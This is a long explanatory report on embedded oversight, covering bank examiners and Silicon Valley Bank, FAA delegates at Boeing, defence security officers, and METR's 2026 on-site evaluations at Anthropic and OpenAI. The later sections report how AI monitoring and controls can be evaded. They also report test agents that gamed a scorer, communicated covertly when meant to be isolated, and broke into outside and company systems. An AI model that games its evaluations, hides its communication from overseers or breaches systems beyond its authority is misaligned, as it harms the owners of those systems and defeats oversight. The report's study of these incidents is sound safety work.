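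The number of OCC examiners inside large banks rose from 430 in 2015 to 517 in 2017, while their share of the OCC's large-bank staff stayed at about 65%. The New York Fed had a similar plan to bring its examiners back to its own offices, but few of them had moved either.

Neither side had measured what difference the location made. Curry's plan could have tested this if the OCC had moved the teams at half of the banks first, then compared how many serious problems the two groups of examiners found and how quickly the banks corrected them. Because the plan stalled, the case for moving examiners still rests on the reviewers' judgement, while the main argument for keeping them in the banks is the cost of rent and travel. The reviewers seem right that examiners benefit from seeing several banks, but rotation can provide that without any new offices. It is less clear whether working inside a bank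 makes an examiner lenient.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew quickly while interest rates were low and put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year, for example, loses about 24% of its value if the market rate rises to 4.5%. A bank can wait for the bond to mature and get its money back, unless its customers want their deposits sooner. Many of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so those customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

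The San Francisco Fed and California's financial regulator examined the bank jointly. The dates show that the San Francisco Fed's supervisors knew about both weaknesses.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Noticed weak management of interest-rate risk in each year's examination, but issued no formal finding |
| 2 November 2021 | Sent formal findings on liquidity |
| By August 2022 | Started preparing a memorandum of understanding |
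| 15 November 2022 | Sent formal findings that covered interest-rate risk |
| January and February 2023 | Had only limited concerns about liquidity |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank failed before they had delivered the memorandum or a planned downgrade |

Examiners found flaws in the stress tests the bank used to estimate how much cash it would need in a crisis. The tests did not separate deposits that were likely to leave from those that were likely to stay, or a market-wide crisis from one confined to the bank. The bank had also not tested its plan for raising emergency funds, and its risk department had failed to challenge the unit that managed its money. In a later ratings letter, the Federal Reserve lowered the bank's liquidity rating because of these problems, but only from "Strong" to "Satisfactory". It warned that the rating would probably fall further if the bank didn't address them.

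The bank then did worse than ignore the advice. It failed its own liquidity tests and still had no workable plan for getting cash under stress, according to the Federal Reserve's review, quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). It also removed hedges, contracts that would have offset some of its losses if interest rates rose, because it was focused on short-run profits and more worried that rates would fall.

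The model from the first section helps explain this choice. Suppose hedges cost a bank $100 million a year, and each year without them carries a 5% chance of a $4 billion loss. They prevent an average loss of $200 million a year, so they are worth buying overall. But if the shareholders have only $1 billion to lose, and depositors and the deposit insurer would bear the rest, the hedges are worth just $50 million a year to the shareholders. The private benefit (B) is half the cost (C), and the other $150 million is harm to outsiders (H). For most of 2022, the bank faced only the prospect of a slightly worse rating, which was unlikely to make up the $50 million difference between B and C.

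The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*. That should have alarmed its supervisors, but such a long list can also hide the most important items. Findings from the bank's last three months concerned cybersecurity, its suppliers and its trust services, which were legitimate concerns but could not have brought down the bank that March. In 2013, the OCC's foreign reviewers had similarly worried that the number of issues made it hard for a large bank's managers to know what to fix first.

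### Why the supervisors waited

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In his cover letter for the Federal Reserve (2023), he blamed the failure first on "a textbook case of mismanagement" and second on his own agency's lack of force. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, supervisors delayed partly because they were "too deliberative" and kept gathering evidence when they already had enough to act. They spent more than seven months on the memorandum of understanding, according to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*.

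Administrative changes also delayed supervision. As the bank grew, the Federal Reserve transferred it from a team that supervised regional banks to one that supervised large banks. The old team was still finishing its examinations when the new one arrived. The new team soon saw that the bank was not ready for its new, stricter standards, but for some time did not increase its scrutiny of interest-rate risk, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Regulators Offer Candid Assessment of the Root Causes*. Then, in the letter conveying the November 2022 findings, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), supervisors postponed the bank's yearly ratings until the first quarter of 2023, when the bank failed. They postponed the ratings to align them with another set and "reduce redundancy".

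A 2018 law, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, relaxed the rules for midsize banks. Barr's team also blamed the way the Federal Reserve applied it, along with a shift towards less assertive supervision, for lowering standards and discouraging supervisors from acting. The American Action Forum, a think tank, praised the agency's candour about its own mistakes but blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases rather than the 2018 law. Higher rates explain the timing of the losses, but every bank faced those rates, and Barr described this bank as an outlier in its interest-rate risk and reliance on uninsured deposits. It is harder to judge how much the law mattered, because supervisors could have issued a finding on interest-rate risk in 2020 or 2021 under the existing rules.

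Supervisors had the access they needed. They identified the right weaknesses but underestimated how dangerous those weaknesses were together, which is why they were still fairly relaxed about liquidity weeks before the bank failed. The bank's failure to follow their advice was therefore only part of the problem.

The supervisors' advice became more expensive to follow with each month they spent collecting evidence, and acting sooner would probably have helped most before interest rates rose. In 2021, the bank could have kept its hedges or bought shorter-term bonds at a modest cost to its profits. By November 2022, rates had risen steeply and its bonds had already lost much of their value. A hedge bought then could only have prevented further losses, and selling the bonds would have turned paper losses into real ones.

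Before the 2007–09 financial crisis, supervisors found risks at big banks but didn't always act on them. GAO's *Bank Supervision* reported in 2019, nearly four years before Silicon Valley Bank failed, that procedures for escalating concerns about large banks were incomplete. The Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed with the report's recommendations.

### Narrower examinations in 2025 and 2026

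Since 2025, the OCC has reduced what its examiners ask of banks. It removed "reputation risk" from the examiners' manual, according to Bloomberg Government's *OCC to Stop Inspecting Banks for Reputation Risk Targeted by GOP*. Critics had complained that the category was broad enough for examiners to push banks into dropping unpopular but lawful customers, such as firearms or cryptocurrency businesses. This is a fair complaint. Giving examiners more discretion, as the foreign reviewers had wanted, also gives them more room to act on political judgements.

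The OCC (2026) then withdrew its guidelines on recovery planning, under which large banks were to choose warning signs of serious trouble and plan how to respond. It described the guidelines as an unnecessary burden. American Banker's *OCC proposes rescinding recovery plan rule for mid-sized banks* recounts that the agency has changed which banks need a plan several times. The guidelines covered banks with at least $50 billion in assets in 2016 and $250 billion from 2018. Regulators under President Biden lowered the threshold to $100 billion after several banks below $250 billion got into difficulty. One of the main faults of Silicon Valley Bank, which the OCC did not supervise, was that it lacked a workable plan for a crisis.

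In October 2025, the OCC also suspended its examinations for discrimination in lending until the end of January. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Pauses Fair Lending Exams Even as It Probes 'Debanking'* (2025) reports that the chief national bank examiner ordered staff to stop pending reviews as soon as possible and to ask their managers how to handle problems already raised with banks. A bank that expects its regulator to drop a finding has a reason to delay correcting it, even when examiners work on site.

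## Company employees who act for the government in aviation and defence

The US government also assigns some of its safety and security work to employees of the firms it oversees. At Boeing, employees called delegates decide whether planes meet federal rules. At defence contractors, a facility security officer protects the government's secrets. A delegate who holds up a delivery annoys the company that pays their salary. Bank examiners can grow too friendly with bankers, but they have a separate employer.

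### How delegation works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, delegates work to manufacturers through a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA authorises the company, which then forms a unit of its own employees to act for the government. These employees can approve designs, carry out tests and issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished plane is safe to operate. Boeing pays the members of its unit, but they legally represent the FAA when they do this work, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*.

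A company that wants this authority must describe its unit and document each member's qualifications, functions and limits, according to Imibo's *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)*. The delegates come from private industry, so they probably learn most of their engineering there rather than from the government. They are supposed to report to managers whom the FAA has approved for the unit, which keeps them out of the production chain of command. A separate FAA office has overseen the scheme since 2019. That office has reported directly to the agency's head of aviation safety since 2021, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*.

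The FAA relies on delegates because it has far fewer engineers than the firms it regulates. View from the Wing reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, though it gives no source. The FAA office that oversees Boeing had 47 employees when government auditors examined it, according to World of Aviation. Even with ten times as many staff, the FAA would struggle to know a new system as well as the people who designed it.

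Delegates have more power than most specialists on a firm's payroll, such as a hospital's infection-control nurse, whose advice the hospital can ignore. Boeing can't deliver a plane without a certificate. This power also exposes delegates to pressure, because a manager who is behind schedule has a good deal to gain from changing a delegate's mind but little reason to pressure an adviser whose advice is optional.

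### The 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its small airliner. Boeing had been planning an entirely new plane. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff investigated the programme, cited an industry analyst's estimate that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

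The resulting 737 MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the plane meets the air. In October 2018, false readings from this sensor led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane more than 20 times before it crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

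The committee's staff blamed Boeing's design and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA, which they considered a result of regulatory capture. During development, Boeing engineers had raised concerns about the software's dependence on a single sensor and about what would happen if the software activated repeatedly. Boeing dismissed these concerns or did too little about them, so the design did not change even though the company had the expertise that delegation is meant to draw on.

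The Department of Transportation's inspector general also examined the programme, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, and found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An agency without that understanding can't judge which decisions are safe to delegate. The auditors also doubted that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's delegates could reliably identify future serious dangers. The FAA accepted all 14 of their recommendations.

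### Pressure on delegates

The FAA opened investigations into possible pressure on Boeing's delegates in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). That August, the FAA (2020) proposed penalties totalling $1.25 million. It alleged that delegates in two units at Boeing's South Carolina plant had reported to unapproved managers for more than a year and a half. It also alleged that managers outside the unit had pressed delegates or interfered with their work between September 2018 and May 2019, and again during the inspection of a 787 in February 2020. At least four managers were involved, according to Claims Journal. Boeing said it would not tolerate undue pressure.

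These allegations concern a factory that builds the 787, so they show that the problem went beyond one programme, but not that pressure on delegates caused the flaws in the 737 MAX. In an August 2021 letter quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021), the FAA told Boeing that its culture appeared to hamper delegates in "communicating openly with the FAA".

A delegate can also have a conflict of interest without anyone applying pressure. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from an engineer, Mr. Kucera, who had to prepare General Electric engines for a test and then conduct the same test for the FAA. If he found a fault, he would be reporting a failure in his own work.

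In the 2020 cases, the FAA found that the delegates had still made sure the planes were safe before certifying them. This is encouraging, but the known cases probably overstate how often delegates resist pressure. Investigators can discover the dispute when a delegate resists, but a certificate signed by a delegate who gave in looks like any other.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Under the law, each delegate that a maker of large airliners selects needs the FAA's approval, and the company's supervisors may not interfere with the delegates. It also required an expert panel to review how delegation worked in practice.

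The panel read 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews, according to AirInsight. It observed a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. It credited Boeing with reorganising the management of delegates, which left fewer opportunities for interference, The Air Current reports, but employees doubted that the company's wider safety programme would last. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. In *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all of them and promised to track whether they were completed.

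On 5 January 2024, the month before the panel reported, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of a 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the plane. The FAA grounded 171 planes, sent more of its own inspectors into the factories of Boeing and its fuselage supplier, and capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. The cap lasted until October 2025, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026).

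In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for new 737 MAX planes, so a government inspector rather than a delegate must have signed the certificate for the plane with the missing bolts. The missing bolts would have been hard to see at that stage, because the plane's interior wall covers the plug. Replacing a delegate with a government employee does little good if both arrive after the mistake is hidden, which is a good argument for stationing inspectors on the production line.

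The FAA's investigation also found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pushed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, even though the delegate had concluded that it did not meet the standards. This happened between September 2023 and February 2024, about three years after Congress outlawed interference by supervisors. The FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319, the most the law allowed, for this incident, for hundreds of quality violations at two factories and for presenting two unairworthy planes for certification. Boeing paid in January 2026, but the public didn't learn of the payment until September.

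Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of business. A rough calculation supports him. If releasing a plane on time saves Boeing $500,000, and the FAA discovers one in every 20 attempts to pressure a delegate, a fine alone would have to exceed $10 million to make the attempt unprofitable. That is over three times what Boeing paid for all the violations together. The production cap probably mattered more to Boeing, because it limited how many planes the company could sell.

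### Giving the authority back

The FAA also took over the final certificates for the 787 in 2022, because of production defects. In August 2023, it tried to return this authority to Boeing, but the door-plug accident halted the plan. The inspector general later found that the FAA had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for its 787 decision, according to View from the Wing. The inspector general urged the FAA to set measurable criteria before returning the authority, and the FAA agreed to set them by 30 September 2025, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee.

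From 29 September 2025, Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors took turns issuing certificates for some planes, switching each week. Over eight months, the FAA saw "comparable production quality findings" from the two groups, so it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 planes from 20 July (FAA, 2026).

This was a much better test than three inspections. The same factories supplied both groups, so a large difference in their findings would have suggested that one was more lenient. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two groups, so its managers had good reason not to interfere with the delegates until the trial was over. The FAA's announcement gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how close the "comparable" findings were.

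The trial was also too short to tell whether delegates catch rare dangers. Suppose Boeing's delegates certified 150 planes in their weeks, and one plane in 1,000 has a potentially fatal defect. The chance that none of the 150 had such a defect is 0.999^150, or about 86%. Even delegates who would have missed every such defect would probably have finished the trial without an error.

The FAA's best argument for returning the authority is that its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. The missing bolts suggest this is a sensible use of their time. The FAA says it will also keep auditing Boeing and monitoring its safety culture. The inspector general is auditing how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, an article on the German aviation site airliners.de.

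Defenders of delegation can also point to the FAA's historical safety record, which HSToday describes as excellent. The agency built much of that record while delegating work to manufacturers, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying. The record doesn't show that delegation made flying safer, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. But critics who want to abolish delegation would need to explain where the government would find thousands of engineers who know the planes as well as Boeing's do.

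### Facility security officers

Defence contractors also have an employee who answers to both the firm and the government. Under 32 C.F.R. Part 117, the federal rule on classified information at private firms, a contractor with access to such information must appoint one of its employees as facility security officer. The officer must be a US citizen with a security clearance and must complete training that the government considers appropriate, some of which the government provides. The officer runs the firm's security programme, which includes training staff, reporting problems to the government and preparing for official reviews. The firm must also inspect itself at least once a year.

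The officer's influence depends on the penalties for breaking the rules. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees contractors, which must send it extensive information about their security procedures. If a firm doesn't meet the requirements, the government can end its facility clearance, making the firm ineligible for classified work. People who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND, describes these penalties alongside those of other security regimes.

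In the model from the first section, a firm has more reason to worry about losing its clearance the more it earns from classified work. Suppose a security measure costs $1 million and saves the firm $200,000, for a net cost of $800,000. A firm that earns $40 million from classified work gains if the measure reduces the chance of losing the clearance by more than 2 percentage points (0.8/40). For a firm that earns $2 million, the reduction has to exceed 40 points. The second firm may do better to give up classified work, which the rules allow. Mitch and colleagues report that some small businesses stay out of defence work because of the burden.

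A facility security officer at a firm that depends on classified work can tell managers that a precaution protects the firm's revenue. Boeing's delegates lack this advantage, because stopping a delivery costs the company money that week. But the threat of losing the firm's clearance also gives the officer a reason to keep quiet about a serious lapse. The government can reduce this temptation by letting firms correct problems before it punishes them. Mitch and colleagues found that most of the regimes they studied reserve penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

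There seems to be no good public evidence that facility security officers reduce leaks. Every cleared contractor must have one, so researchers can't compare these firms with similar ones that have no officer. A firm may also never learn that a spy has copied its files. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which of the regimes produced the best security.

### Lessons for AI developers

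Mitch and colleagues identify four things a security regime needs: a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Their examples show how a regime can fail when one of these is weak.

| What the regime protects | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Patients' health records | The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 at one point, while complaints rose |
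| Federal agencies' cloud services | Slow approvals led some agencies to use uncertified services |
| Payment card data | Some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so firms with serious gaps got certificates |
| The electricity grid | Some firms didn't fully follow the standards while they were voluntary |
| High-risk chemical plants | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years |

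The clearest lesson is that an AI developer's in-house security officer would need regular checks by outsiders, however good their training. The Department of Defense used to let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity requirements. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract. Health regulators also found widespread violations when they began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves.

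Mitch and colleagues outline three possible regimes for AI developers. Congress could impose security standards on all developers of high-risk models, the government could require them only of developers that sell to federal agencies, or the industry could run its own certification scheme. They expect the first to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden. The second would resemble the contractors' regime and have the same gap, because a developer could avoid the rules by giving up federal business. The third would give developers the weakest reason to join, though their involvement might produce more practical rules. These comparisons are the researchers' judgements, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies for the study.

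AI developers would be easier to oversee than most of these industries in one respect, because there are so few of them. The health-records regime covers more than a million organisations, and when it had only 60 investigators, that meant about 17,000 for each. A government team of 60 could visit every frontier AI developer regularly. It would still know less about a new model than the people who built it, as the FAA knew less than Boeing about MCAS, so it would be tempted to delegate oversight to the developers' own employees. But former employees of AI companies have described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a desire not to slow progress. Delegates at these companies could expect the kind of schedule pressure that Boeing's delegates faced, from managers who are also racing a competitor.

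## METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside researchers examine sensitive work from inside the company. Most of these researchers came from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its funding makes it more independent than Boeing's delegates, though it can't do this work without the companies' cooperation.

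### What testers can't see from outside

Outside testers usually use a model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns the model's answer. They can learn this way whether the model can write a program that attacks a computer, but not what the company's own agents can access or who monitors them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence about rogue agents into means, motive and opportunity. API tests measure means well and provide some evidence of motive, but opportunity depends largely on the company. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one task out of 10,000, and two companies each give it a million tasks a week, so each faces about 100 attempts. If one company's monitors stop 99% of them and the other's stop 50%, about one attempt succeeds at the first company and 50 at the second, even though an API test of the model would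 give the same result for both.

Working on site also lets an evaluator compare what managers say with what they do, and follow up a surprising answer with the engineer who built the system. Charnock and colleagues add that a company can show more to someone in a secure room than to someone who logs in over the internet, because a thief might steal the login details.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

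In March 2026, METR's David Rein spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and its staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout.

Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours and some of the others by the time METR announced the visit. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage.

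Rein thought the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) within days or weeks. It was much less likely to catch any particular attack. For example, monitors with a 20% chance of catching each attack have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten attacks, but on average they miss eight of the ten.

The models of the time were poor attackers. Rein asked them to classify 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad. The best model classified 59% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A human researcher got about 90% on a sample of 12. In a June progress report, METR (2026) added that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. But much of Rein's confidence depended on the models not knowing how the monitoring worked, so his assessment could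 go out of date quickly.

Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, while some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. In May, METR published more of his findings in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

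### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

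Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them for the investigation, but it gave them about $400,000 of free model usage.

On 29 July, OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or concealed their actions, and whether the test had encouraged them to misbehave. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive the security breach was, and how the company planned to prevent another. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into the company's own systems after 13 July.

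In July, METR had called for inquiries into the motives behind serious incidents and how training had produced them, according to The Decoder. OpenAI let the researchers study the agents' reasoning but not how training had produced it.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The researchers asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board.

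The researchers could check OpenAI's claim that this larger set was nearly complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

METR's staff could not query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and denied access even to its own researchers. So they couldn't rerun it in slightly different circumstances to see what changed its behaviour. They also had to ask OpenAI for the infrastructure data they needed, because they had no direct access to it. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke with them in some depth.

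The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the team didn't catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view uncritically. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception by the assistants but couldn't rule it out.

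Despite these limits, the investigation changed the public explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported in July that its agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack. The researchers also concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted method.

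According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote that the outside researchers' work had informed its analysis and that advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike had helped validate its key findings. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

### Who controlled the findings

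OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report. It allowed them to quote 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version quoted more than 100. The researchers could describe the terms of their visit and say whether they thought OpenAI had removed anything important that the report didn't describe.

METR's researchers also admitted that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. Rotating the researchers would not remove this pressure, because METR would still need companies to invite it.

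METR's later work at Anthropic had different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a company document. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. METR also spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, using internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had far more access for this study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

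METR could still publish its main conclusions. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

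This is a reasonable defence, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. An evaluator with more access sees more secrets, so a larger share of its evidence may have to stay private. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator examine the redacted evidence.

### What the companies did about it

The table compares the main weaknesses METR reported with what each company did. One comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR wrote during the 11-week study. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

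| Weakness | Company's response | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A bug left some of Anthropic's agent activity unmonitored | Fixed it within 24 hours | METR reported the fix |
| Anthropic's monitoring had other unknown weaknesses | Fixed some of them | METR reported this without a number |
| Anthropic's security controls had a gap | Was working on improvements | Rein expected them to make the problem he described unlikely |
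| OpenAI's first set of transcripts had gaps | Supplied a much larger set | Wijk and colleagues tested it with 100 random messages |
| Anthropic's July models might have crossed a warning threshold | Promised its own analysis and new safety measures | None when Anthropic made the promise |

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found some that its first search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then expanded its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious. It might have found the fourth incident anyway, but the discovery is an example of a benefit that an adoption rate would leave out.

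Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may also share confidential information with METR's researchers.

### What two visits can't measure

METR's visits to Anthropic in March 2026 and OpenAI in July and August show that placements at AI developers are feasible. Both companies gave outsiders access to sensitive work, and the outsiders learned something important within days or weeks. But neither visit showed how often developers adopt outsiders' recommendations. METR reported that Anthropic had fixed "some" of "several" weaknesses, which is too vague to calculate a rate. OpenAI's agreement excluded safeguards, so the researchers could not recommend improvements to them.

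Even a perfect adoption rate at Anthropic could have been misleading. Rein suspected that the monitoring system had at least 5 to 20 basic flaws that agents could exploit, so some could have remained even if Anthropic had fixed everything he reported. The 24-hour repair was also an easy test, since the bug was evidently quick to fix and Anthropic wanted its monitors to work. A recommendation to delay a profitable model for three months would be a much harder one.

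There is also a selection effect, so neither case shows what a reluctant developer would do. Anthropic had already described many of the systems Rein examined in a risk report of its own, and was already improving some of them. It may have been unusually willing to act on criticism. OpenAI invited researchers after an incident that had disrupted its own work, so it had strong reasons to change its safeguards whether or not the researchers came.

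Two cases would be too few even without these problems. If visits led to lasting improvements at only half of all developers, two developers chosen at random would both improve a quarter of the time. A better test would involve recording every recommendation at the start of a visit and having someone outside the company check months later which ones it had adopted. It would also need a comparison group of similar developers, or similar teams within one developer, that had to wait for their visit.

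## The embedded-evaluator programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's first visits lasted days or weeks, and the companies decided whether to allow more. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised more permanent arrangements. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent and METR as an example of a suitable evaluator.

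OpenAI's Sam Altman replied the same day. He wrote on X that employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Employees differ a great deal in what they can see, so the phrase leaves the evaluators' level of access unclear. It also doesn't settle who picks the evaluators or what they can publish. By the end of the month, the companies had two standards to work from, one much stricter than the other.

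### A strict standard and a loose one

The strict standard is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked all frontier AI developers to admit evaluators, on at least these conditions:

1. The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The evaluators have full editorial control.
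2. The developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. The evaluators can publish their findings, methods and terms of access, and can speak to the developer's board without a filter. Redactions follow a time-limited process and protect only certain interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
4. The developer can't retaliate over unflattering findings, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluators can be confident of keeping their funding.
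5. The evaluators have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees.

The fifth condition goes further than the two pledges of "employee-like" access, which a junior engineer also has. Several signatories have an interest in the outcome because they run evaluation organisations that would gain work if developers agreed. One is Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, which signed an agreement with OpenAI two months later. He and the others signed in a personal capacity.

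The loose standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) signed at a meeting with President Trump on 29 September. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices. The Accord is voluntary, and a company could apparently satisfy the clause on evaluators with one auditor who visits once a year and has no contact with its engineers.

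### Anthropic chooses Accenture

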